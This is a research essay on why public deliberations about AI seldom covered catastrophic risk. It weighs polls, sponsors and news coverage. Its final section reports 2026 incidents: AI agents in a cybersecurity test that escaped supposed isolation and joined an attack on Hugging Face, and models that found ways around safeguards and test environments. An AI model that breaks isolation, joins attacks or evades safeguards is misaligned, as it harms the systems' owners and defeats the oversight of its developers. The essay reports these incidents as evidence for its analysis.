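The best direct measure from before ChatGPT is a YouGov poll that asks Britons to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the share who picked robots or AI was 5 per cent in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent around the time of the extinction statement. No other cause gained over the last 15 months of that period. This is good evidence that worry about catastrophe rose before the deliberations, though the rise may have been a reaction to the headlines. YouGov also found that the share naming nuclear war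 rose from 43 to 61 per cent within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, then slipped to 55 by 2023. The share of Britons who expected extinction in their own lifetime did not rise in 2023. YouGov asked about extinction again in January 2025 (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*), and its figure for AI would help to settle whether the rise lasted.

The share of Britons who thought the government should have contingency plans for threats from robots or AI rose from 27 per cent in 2016 to 44 per cent in January 2022, which YouGov called the biggest change for any threat on its list. It reached 64 per cent in 2023. The first 17 points of the rise came before ChatGPT, in years when the known British public deliberations covered only current uses of AI.

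In the United States, YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first two results come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023) and a follow-up poll a few days later. YouGov asked again that November. MarketingProfs, a trade website, reported the 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) gives the last two.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
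|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The first poll took place days after the letter calling for a pause became public, so it is unknown how many Americans would have said the same in 2022. The share then fell by ten points over 20 months and partly recovered. If the March 2025 poll had the same margin of error as the June one, about four points, a gap of up to 5.7 points between them could be due to chance, so the six-point recovery is barely larger than chance could explain. A sponsor who followed these figures would have been more willing to include catastrophic risk in the autumn of 2023 than a year later. Meta held forums in both autumns. The first agenda left out catastrophic risk, and the second probably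 did too.

The British government's tracker survey has no known question on extinction, but it asks for the one word that best represents how people feel about AI. The government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports that between the summers of 2022 and 2024, the number of people who typed "scary" rose from 292 to 444, while the number who typed "robot" fell from 228 to 103. These are counts rather than percentages, and the later figures come from 3,225 valid answers. The report suggests that the public has moved from sensational ideas about AI to more realistic ones. That is plausible, but the word "scary" doesn't show what people are scared of.

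The same survey series interviews by telephone about 200 people who hardly use digital technology. Among those who had heard of AI, the share expecting it to harm society rose from 3 per cent in July 2022 to 38 per cent a year later, according to the UK government. Few of them can have formed this view by using a chatbot.

The tracker's results for the whole population are less useful on this point. In 2023, 14 per cent expected AI to be good for society and 58 per cent were neutral, according to UKAuthority, a trade publication. A year later, 43 per cent expected good effects and about 20 per cent were neutral. Such a large shift in one year suggests that the wording of the question or the grouping of the answers had changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's survey of particular technologies cannot show a trend in views on catastrophe either.

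### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters can find that three-quarters of the public worry about AI as a threat to humanity, or that hardly anyone does, depending on what they ask.

| What the pollster asked | Answer | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity? | 75% are | Britain, December 2025 |
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | 43% are | United States, June 2025 |
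| Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% say so | US voters, May–June 2026 |
| Which three causes of extinction are most likely? | 16% include AI | United States, August 2025 |
| What do you think of first when you think of AI? | 17% name something apocalyptic, 52% everyday effects | Britain, 2023 |
| Which two issues matter most to you? | 6% include AI | US voters, May–June 2026 |

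The 75 per cent figure comes from YouGov, and the American ranking comes from a YouGov poll of 1,128 people (YouGov, 2025). The two figures for voters come from a poll of 3,008 people described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The rows come from different countries and years, so the gaps between them are only approximate.

The American poll of 7–11 April 2023 is a fairer comparison, because the same people answered several versions of the question. It found that 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 66 per cent for nuclear weapons, 66 per cent for world war, 53 per cent for a pandemic and 52 per cent for climate change. AI ranked fifth of nine causes. Only 43 per cent had earlier said they were concerned about human extinction in general, which is inconsistent, since extinction by AI is a form of human extinction.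 YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. The first poll had asked about AI after a question that quoted the open letter on "profound risks to society and humanity", but the follow-up dropped that order and got the same 46 per cent.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier study in which Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, but the median was about 15 per cent. Someone who believed in a 15 per cent chance would presumably rank AI among the country's leading issues, and very few people do. In Jain's poll, a quarter of voters both thought extinction through AI likely and left AI out of their top two issues.

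A sponsor with four days to fill has to choose between subjects, so the rankings are probably a better guide than the direct questions to how public opinion would influence that choice. Catastrophic risk ranks below other subjects. An organiser could truthfully say that most people worry about AI's threat to humanity and that most would rather discuss something else. This is the most favourable reading of the public-concern explanation, because it would mean that sponsors left catastrophic risk out by following public opinion.

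Rankings of public concern also have a weakness, because they record what people think before studying the subject. After studying AI for a week, members of the People's Panel asked for protection against its use as a weapon of mass destruction. A sponsor who bases the agenda on a ranking therefore assumes part of what the deliberation is meant to find out.

### Where worry rose most

Among Americans' worries about AI, the one that has clearly grown since 2024 is about work. In Quinnipiac University's polls (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found a rise from 64 to 71 per cent between 2024 and 2026 on a similar question. In Britain, seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects in May 2026,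 according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

Agendas tracked public opinion only loosely, even on jobs, a major public worry. The Global Dialogues asked about jobs, and members of the Belgian and Swiss panels chose work as a theme. But none of the 12 questions at Meta's 2023 forum was about employment, and the 2024 Cambridge dialogues covered four government missions that did not include it.

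General concern has not risen steadily. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. But among Americans under 30, the share more concerned than excited in Pew's polls almost doubled, from 29 per cent in December 2022 to 55 per cent in June 2026. In British polls by the ONS (2026), the national statistics office, people have most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues since October 2022, so a government guided by public concern alone might not have commissioned anything on AI.

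A proper cross-country test would need several countries to have asked the same survey question about catastrophe before and after 2022, and to have held at least one deliberation in each period. No country has done all of this. The closest case is French-speaking Switzerland, where most respondents to the organisers' survey worried about uncontrollable AI but the assembly had no session on it. But the organisers may have settled the programme before they saw the answers, because they drew the assembly's members from those respondents.

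### The reasons organisers gave

Organisers usually publish their reasons for holding an exercise. These reasons mention public unease fairly often but are seldom about catastrophe. Belgium's government chose AI because it was a hot topic, and Connected by Data argued that AI will affect everyone. The Collective Intelligence Project, whose 2023 exercise on risk came closest to addressing catastrophe, wanted results that could guide tests of AI models.

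The fullest statement comes from Public Voices in AI, a British project of 2024–25 that aimed to ensure that AI developers, researchers and policymakers listen to the public. The Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Elgon Social Research and teams at the University of Sheffield and University College London ran it. They reviewed over 300 studies from around the world, surveyed more than 3,500 people in Britain and asked over 4,000 AI researchers what they thought of involving the public. They also recruited community researchers in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton, and paid groups such as the Migrants' Rights Network to lead projects with people negatively affected by AI.

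UKAIRS's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public want*, a proposal for a conference session, gives the reasons for all this: AI brings risks to "people's livelihoods and welfare", low public confidence could hold the technology back, and the people most affected have the least say. The proposal does not list extinction as a reason. The project also worked with members of the People's Panel, who advised on its resources for researchers and developers and were most interested in a web comic called *Let's Talk About AI*.

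This is good evidence of motive, because the consortium had just reviewed over 300 studies and knew what the public had said. It is weaker evidence of what the public wants, because the review, like the Ada Lovelace Institute's smaller one in 2023, depended on what earlier researchers had asked. If few of them asked about catastrophe, a reviewer would find little concern about it, and the next project would have little reason to ask.

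Rose, formerly of Meta, argues more directly from public anxiety, which he writes has reached "a boiling point" and should guide policy. He describes worries about jobs, mental health, misinformation and the environment. He mentions existential risk once, in a list of issues that make AI hard to govern. His second reason for consulting the public is that Americans distrust both the federal government and technology executives, which would justify consultation on any subject.

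One petition made the link between extinction risk and public deliberation that the organisers did not. It called on the British government to hold an urgent national citizens' assembly on AI and enact everything the assembly recommended, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within 30 years. It had 85 signatures when it closed on 24 September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* (2025). The same page lists a petition for watermarks on AI-generated material with 3,084 signatures.

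Signature counts are a poor measure of public opinion, because most people never see a given petition and those who sign are self-selected. This petition had 85 supporters, which is evidence that there was hardly any organised demand, though the petition could still be right. Extinction was only half of its argument. Right after citing Hinton's estimate, the petitioner raised the possible loss of millions of jobs.

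### Everyday harms as a strategy

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer a reason why worry about extinction produces so little pressure. They accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but argue that campaigners who want strong rules should talk about jobs and children instead. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, and children also scored well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and existential risk came last.

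The result fits the polls, in which AI becomes a lower priority whenever people have to rank it against other issues. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the finding when it says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", since it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups. The scores are also relative, so a theme can come last because the other five are strong, and the test could not show whether anyone would have signed a petition about extinction. Messages on weapons of mass destruction did better than those on existential risk, although both can concern catastrophic risk as defined here. So people may respond badly to the general idea of extinction but still take an interest in a specific way that many people could die.

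Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people push away reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test did not examine any of these mechanisms, and British opinion counts against the idea that people avoid the subject of mass death. In 2023, 88 per cent of Britons wanted contingency plans for nuclear threats and 62 per cent wanted them for meteorites. The paper explains the nuclear figure by citing Hiroshima and the memory of the Second World War, but this does not explain the meteorite figure, since nobody living has seen a meteorite destroy a city.

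The paper's advice is about mobilising people, not informing them. A campaign message gets a few seconds of attention, but a panel has days and can question experts, so a topic that makes a weak slogan may still be a good subject for deliberation. The advice also makes the evidence on agendas harder to interpret, because a charity that feared extinction and followed it would hold panels on jobs and children, and a rater would mark catastrophic risk as "absent" from them. The paper is dated 10 November 2025, too late to have influenced almost all the exercises examined here, though organisers may have reasoned the same way earlier.

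Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that when an issue ranks low with the public, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens to it. This would limit how far public concern can explain the agendas. Their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries found that AI ranked well below war, climate change and unemployment. If they are right, a sponsor could ignore widespread but shallow worry about extinction without consequence.

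### More exercises on the same subjects

Public concern could still explain why there were more exercises, even if it didn't change their topics. On this view, worried publics wanted a say, and sponsors gave them one but asked about whatever the sponsors already cared about. This fits Rose's account, which contrasts the few scattered efforts of early 2023 with a growing set now, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI. Public Voices in AI reported "enormous appetite" for involvement, particularly among people whom AI harms most.

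The reply is plausible, and it would explain how general concern could jump in 2023 without any exercise reaching "discussed". But the British record gives it little support. Five known exercises took place there in the nearly seven years before ChatGPT's release, about 0.7 a year, and three (the People's Panel, the Cambridge dialogues and the Stewardship Summits) in the nearly four years after it, about 0.8 a year. Both lists are probably incomplete, and the numbers are too small to rule out a real increase.

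Most of the apparent growth is abroad and among companies, where no earlier count exists for comparison. Companies had also begun to sell chatbots, which gave them a simpler reason to start asking about them. The general spread of public deliberation would have brought some of the extra panels anyway.

The American panels that Rose names would be a better test, because their organisers could draw on three years of polls. If public concern shapes topics as well as numbers, their briefings should cover jobs heavily. A session on losing control of AI would be more surprising, and the organisers' reasons for including it would be worth reading.

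## Did sponsors or the news change the agendas?

Sponsors decided what participants discussed. The news mostly influenced when sponsors held their exercises, and it made AI an obvious subject. Neither led to any known session on catastrophic risk, so there is little difference between the exercises to explain. Since ChatGPT's release, catastrophic risk came up in four exercises and was absent, or probably absent, from seven. Too little is known about another six to rate them.

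### How to tell the two apart

Sponsors follow the news, so the two explanations overlap. A ministry may commission a panel on AI because chatbots are in the news, but it still chooses whether the panel will discuss schools or weapons.

If sponsors set the agendas, deliberations held in the same month should cover different topics depending on the sponsor. If agendas follow the news, they should change together across all sponsors, and change back when coverage fades.

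The news may also change only some sponsors' agendas. In an invented example, companies covered catastrophic risk in none of their exercises before a major warning, and charities covered it in 20 per cent. If the shares afterwards were 30 per cent for companies and 50 per cent for charities, both would have risen by 30 points, and the news would be the more likely cause. If they were 0 and 50 per cent, the warning would have changed only the charities' agendas. Separating the effect of sponsors from that of the news therefore requires comparing different sponsors at the same time and the same sponsor at different times.

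### Sponsors under the same headlines

The table lists the exercises by date. "Research body" covers universities, academies and research institutes, and "non-profit" covers charities and campaign groups.

| Exercise | Date | Type of sponsor | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society dialogue | 2016 | Research body | Absent |
| RSA jury | 2018 | Non-profit, funded by an AI company | Absent |
| Juries on explaining AI | Reported 2019 | Public body | Not known, probably absent |
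| Citizens' Biometrics Council | 2020 and 2022 | Research body | Not known, probably absent |
| NHS AI Lab dialogue | Reported 2022 | Public body | Not known, probably absent |
| Ranking of AI risks | June 2023 | Non-profit, with an AI company | Mentioned, but outside the main tally |
| Anthropic's public constitution | 2023 | Company | Not known |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants | 2023 | Company | Not known |
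| Meta's forum on chatbots | October 2023 | Company | Absent |
| People's Panel on AI | November 2023 | Non-profit | Mentioned |
| Belgian citizens' panel | February–April 2024 | Public body | Mentioned |
| South Korean discussion meeting | July 2024 | Public body | Not known |
| Dialogues in Nigeria, Japan and Germany | July–August 2024 | Research body | Not known, probably absent |
| Dialogues in Liverpool and Cambridge | September 2024 | Research body | Not known, probably absent |
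| IPPOSI jury on health care | September–December 2024 | Non-profit | Not known, probably absent |
| Meta's forum on agents | October 2024 | Company | Not known, probably absent |
| Stewardship Summits | 2024–25 | Research body | Absent |
| Global Dialogues | To 2025 | Non-profit | Not known, probably no higher than mentioned |
| Swiss citizens' assembly | 2025 | Research body | Mentioned |
| Baden-Württemberg assembly | Reported 2025 | Research body | Not known |
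| UN Development Programme's work | Reported 2025 | Public body | Not known |
| Industry-wide forum on agents | November 2025 | Companies | Not known, probably absent |

Meta's forum on chatbots and the People's Panel were the two deliberations closest in time, meeting within a few days of each other around the Bletchley summit. Their participants had seen much the same headlines, but the Panel's agenda mentioned catastrophic risk and Meta's did not. This fits the explanation that sponsors shaped the agendas. However, Meta's deliberative poll in four countries needed far more preparation, so Meta must have fixed its remit much earlier than Connected by Data, the Panel's sponsor, and this may account for some of the difference.

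In the autumn of 2024, three other sponsors held public deliberations within four months of each other. The University of Cambridge asked about a new government's missions, IPPOSI about health care and Meta about AI agents. These subjects matched the sponsors' own work and had almost nothing in common, but all three deliberations have the same rating because none of the subjects gave the organisers much reason to bring up mass death.

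Counting "probably absent" as absent gives 11 rated exercises since 2022. None of the three sponsored by companies mentioned catastrophic risk, while four of the eight with other sponsors did. If the type of sponsor made no difference, all four mentions would still fall outside the companies' exercises about 21 per cent of the time. The result also depends on how one classifies the June 2023 ranking of risks, which a non-profit sponsored with OpenAI as a partner. Counting it as a company exercise would give companies one mention in four.

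The split by timing is slightly sharper. Three of the four rated exercises that met within a year of the extinction statement mentioned catastrophic risk, compared with one of the seven that met later. The Stewardship Summits count as later because their rating rests on the London event of July 2025. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time, or 18 per cent without the ranking of risks, which the main tally also excludes. This is the table's best evidence that the news changed the agendas, but it is weak. Rating the Belgian panel "not known", as its sparse record allows, would weaken it further.

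The subject entered those four exercises through a pool of statements to vote on, recordings from a summit, a reading list and a recruitment questionnaire. No organiser is known to have asked a speaker to explain it.

### The same sponsor in different years

No sponsor is known to have held similar deliberations on AI both before and after ChatGPT's release, which would have been the most useful comparison. The closest substitute comes from studies by a British government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, although they were not mini-publics. In March 2022 the research company BritainThinks surveyed 4,120 adults for the Centre about six uses of AI and held focus groups. The themes were transparency, accountability and fairness. When the Centre asked about foundation models in 2023, participants still talked about jobs, bias and wrong answers.

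Meta's forums likewise moved on with its products, and the extinction warnings left no visible trace in either series.

The Collective Intelligence Project is the only sponsor whose agendas are consistent with attention to catastrophic risk rising and falling with the news, though its 2023 ranking of risks and its later Global Dialogues had different purposes.

The remit probably mattered more than who ran the discussions. Hopkins Van Mil worked on both the People's Panel and the Cambridge dialogues, less than a year apart, but only the Panel, which had an open remit, is known to have touched on catastrophe.

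### Choosing a topic and changing minds

The table records only the sponsor's choice of topic, which does not necessarily change what participants conclude. Participants became more favourable to AI, or less afraid of it, at exercises sponsored by a company (Meta), a government (Belgium), a university (EPFL in Lausanne) and a campaign group (Connected by Data). The rise in favourable views at Meta's forum is therefore hard to attribute to the company's commercial interest. Learning about AI may generally reassure people, or all four exercises may have been reassuring because none had a session on the gravest dangers.

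An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Meta's 2023 forum had a comparison group that did not deliberate, but no group that deliberated with a different briefing. The organisers could have measured the effect of the agenda by giving a random half of the participants an extra hour in which two researchers debated the risk of losing control of AI, then comparing the two halves at the end.

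### What the news covered

The news could have changed agendas only if there was more news about AI and more of it concerned catastrophe. The amount of AI news clearly grew. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India. The articles ran from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, and the monthly average rose from 132 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the six months after.

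To see how the articles described AI, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence refers to, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label for danger rose from 37.7 per cent before ChatGPT to 44.8 per cent afterwards. Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 such articles a month before and about 377 after. The share of labels that were warnings tripled. Two people also read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 per cent.

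Most of this danger had little to do with extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to specific abuses, such as fraud, and secondly to threats from AI that the articles did not specify. The share of sentences about unspecified threats roughly doubled, to between 28 and 30.5 per cent. These might have made readers think of catastrophe, but equally of unemployment. The sample also ended the day after the extinction statement, so it covers the reaction to ChatGPT and the March letter but almost none of the reaction to the statement.

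Two studies covering a longer period suggest that catastrophe remained a minor theme. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to summarise the negative effects of AI described in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, dated between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted these effects into six kinds of risk, and existential risk was the fifth most common. It appeared in 6.7 per cent of the articles in North America and 9.0 per cent in Europe and the Middle East. Societal risks appeared in 52.2 per cent of all the articles.

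These figures allow a rough check on whether the news explains the agendas. The People's Panel had spent about six hours discussing AI by its third day in London. If the organisers had divided that time as the newspapers divided their coverage, existential risk would have received between 24 and 32 minutes, enough for a rating of "discussed". The Panel and every other known exercise gave it less, so organisers must have filtered out catastrophic risk to some extent, even if they never decided to.

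The same team compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos 2025), sorting the harms in 12,385 articles from the same period into seven categories. The category for unsafe and failing AI systems, which includes loss of control, came up in 20.0 per cent of American articles, behind socioeconomic and environmental harm at 37.3 per cent and malicious use at 31.1 per cent. But this category also includes ordinary unreliability, and American coverage differed by political leaning. Right-wing outlets wrote of AI annihilating humankind, whereas left-wing ones wrote that ChatGPT's guardrails were crude and easily broken. Which "safety" problem an organiser had read about would therefore have depended on the newspaper.

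Both studies by Allaham's team leave out most paywalled articles, which officials and charity directors may be more likely than the general public to read. They also combine almost three years of articles, so they cannot show whether coverage of extinction peaked in 2023 and then faded. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) covers a longer period and counts articles about AI risk of any kind in one paywalled newspaper, the Wall Street Journal. Such articles made up 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.70 per cent in 2025, rising especially sharply after 2022.

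Coverage of AI's risks in general had thus not faded by 2025, but the exercises were mentioning catastrophe less often. If overall coverage drove the agendas, the later exercises should have mentioned catastrophe more often. News could still explain the change if coverage of extinction in particular faded, but no study here measures that coverage month by month. The Journal's readers are also mainly interested in business, and many of the risks it reports may be risks to companies.

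### Who wrote about extinction

Opinion articles provide better evidence on sponsors, because researchers can see who wrote them. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were about AI rather than just mentioning it. Three readers judged whether each piece argued mainly about a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. The long-term category covered hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence, so it was somewhat broader than catastrophic risk.

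| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

The rows differ slightly from Bruinsma and colleagues' group totals. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote 21 articles according to the rows and 24 according to the totals. By both counts, none of their articles were about long-term risk. If the type of author made no difference, the chance of this result would be less than 2 per cent. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and counting those four as one raises the chance to between 3 and 5 per cent.

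Politicians and charities also commission many citizens' panels. In Sweden, they read the same news as the academics but chose different subjects, as the sponsor explanation predicts. All 15 articles by computer scientists also avoided long-term risk. After ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risk increased much more than those on long-term risk. The sample is small and comes from one country. It ends a week before the Bletchley summit, so it cannot show whether the summit changed anyone's mind.

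### Do extinction headlines crowd out present harms?

A sponsor that took the risk of extinction seriously could still have a reason to keep it off the agenda. Critics of the 2023 warnings argued that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could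 cause, how likely it was and how serious it would be.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines had inconsistent effects on views of immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had seen them also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated those harms as less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment. In all three experiments, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

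So there is little evidence that mentioning extinction makes lay people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. That result applies less well to a panel's timetable, because an hour on extinction leaves an hour less for other topics. The experiments also tested a much weaker influence, five headlines rather than a morning with an expert, and measured reactions immediately, whereas panel members return to a subject over several days. Saving time is a better reason for a sponsor to leave out catastrophic risk than protecting participants from distraction.

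### Six weeks before Bletchley

The People's Panel shows how the news and a sponsor's choice can combine, because its timetable is unusually well documented.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Weeks after the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May | Extinction statement | 0 |
| Mid-September | Announcement of the AI Fringe | 15 |
| 11 October | Facilitators announce the Panel | 19 |
| Late October | Members meet online for two hours | 21 |
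| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit | 22 |
| 3 November | Members present their recommendations | 22 |

Connected by Data designed and delivered the Panel in the six weeks to 3 November, so work began about 22 September, days after the Fringe was announced and almost four months after the extinction statement. The organisers timed the Panel to the summit and the Fringe because they wanted the findings that same week, while journalists and policymakers were still paying attention to AI.

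The initiative came from the organisers rather than their funders. KCESP, the Kavli Centre that supported the Panel, reports that Connected by Data and Hopkins Van Mil approached it. KCESP adds that the conversation about AI seemed to grow more urgent every day, but listening to the public was still rare. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison, who founded Connected by Data, and Davies similarly recall that in 2023 AI "was never far from the news". Their examples include companies rushing to add features like ChatGPT's to their products, and the government's decision to host the summit.

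The organisers had settled the outline of the agenda by the middle of the six weeks. In HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), dated 11 October, the facilitators said that members would attend and discuss key events at the Fringe, then give a verdict on AI with recommendations for government, industry, civil society and academia. This tied the Panel to a programme meant to look beyond frontier AI safety. Connected by Data also helped edit the AI Fringe report, along with the Ada Lovelace Institute, Milltown Partners and two other organisations.

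Haste probably contributed. It takes time to write a balanced briefing on a disputed danger and to find speakers who disagree about it, so an organiser with six weeks will naturally reuse an existing programme. But haste does not explain everything, because the subject was easier to cover that week than at almost any other time, with ministers, company leaders and leading researchers discussing it 50 miles away.

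Connected by Data wanted press attention, and a verdict on extinction from a panel of ordinary people would have been an obvious story in the week of a summit on frontier AI. Organisers who simply followed the news would have given members a session on extinction. Connected by Data instead asked them its own question, who should have a say in AI. The Panel's date and audience followed from the news, but the sponsor chose most of what members heard.

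### The warnings of 2026

The events of 2026 are a second test of whether the news changed the agendas. They are in some ways a better test, because the 2023 warnings were predictions, and by the summer of 2026 AI systems had done some of the things that worried researchers. METR, which tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Landemore and Tang describe models that had begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments, and researchers who had left leading AI companies amid disagreements about catastrophic risk. More than 1,300 employees of such companies called on Washington to back an international slowdown. Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace followed on 12 September.

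These events could change agendas where the 2023 warnings did not, because they give organisers something concrete to describe. When the Royal Society held its workshops in 2016, nobody could describe a real case of AI agents escaping their limits. Organisers can now describe one and ask members what a company should have to do after such an incident. None of these events involved mass death or an irreversible loss of control, so a panel that studied the Hugging Face attack only as a security failure would still not count as having "discussed" catastrophic risk. It would also have to consider where such behaviour might lead.

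It is too early to know how sponsors have responded. An organiser who started on the day of Amodei's essay and worked as fast as Connected by Data did in 2023 would finish on 24 October. Most sponsors are slower. The Belgian panel first met about eight months after the extinction statement, and a panel that took as long after Amodei's essay would first meet in May 2027. The lack of a reported exercise by early October therefore does not show whether the warnings moved sponsors. Anyone repeating the search should date each exercise by when its sponsor wrote the remit.

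The early responses differ by who made them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to their systems, similar to that of employees. Neither promise involves the public. Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI 11 days after the essay, and their own essay opens with the company leaders' statements. Landemore had long favoured assemblies, but in August she had still left protection from extinction to world leaders, so her agenda changed within weeks. The news seems to have changed the question here, but only for people who already wanted to ask the public. Tang, as co-author, may also have contributed to the change.

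Frazier introduces his October interview with Tang by saying that demand for AI regulation had surged in recent months and that polls are of limited use in determining what kind of regulation people want. An assembly commissioned for those reasons could deal with any part of AI, so readers could tell from its remit whether the incidents had reached the agenda.

The industry-wide forum that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced for later in 2026 should be the most informative case. The lab held the previous one in November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face attack. If the next briefing covers what agents might do against their operators' wishes, that would suggest the news changed the agenda, since the sponsors had probably left catastrophic risk out before. The new forum will have more sponsors and a broader scope, which weakens the comparison. The date of the briefing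 matters as much as its contents, because if the companies had agreed the questions before July, we could learn little from the agenda about the effect of the incidents.
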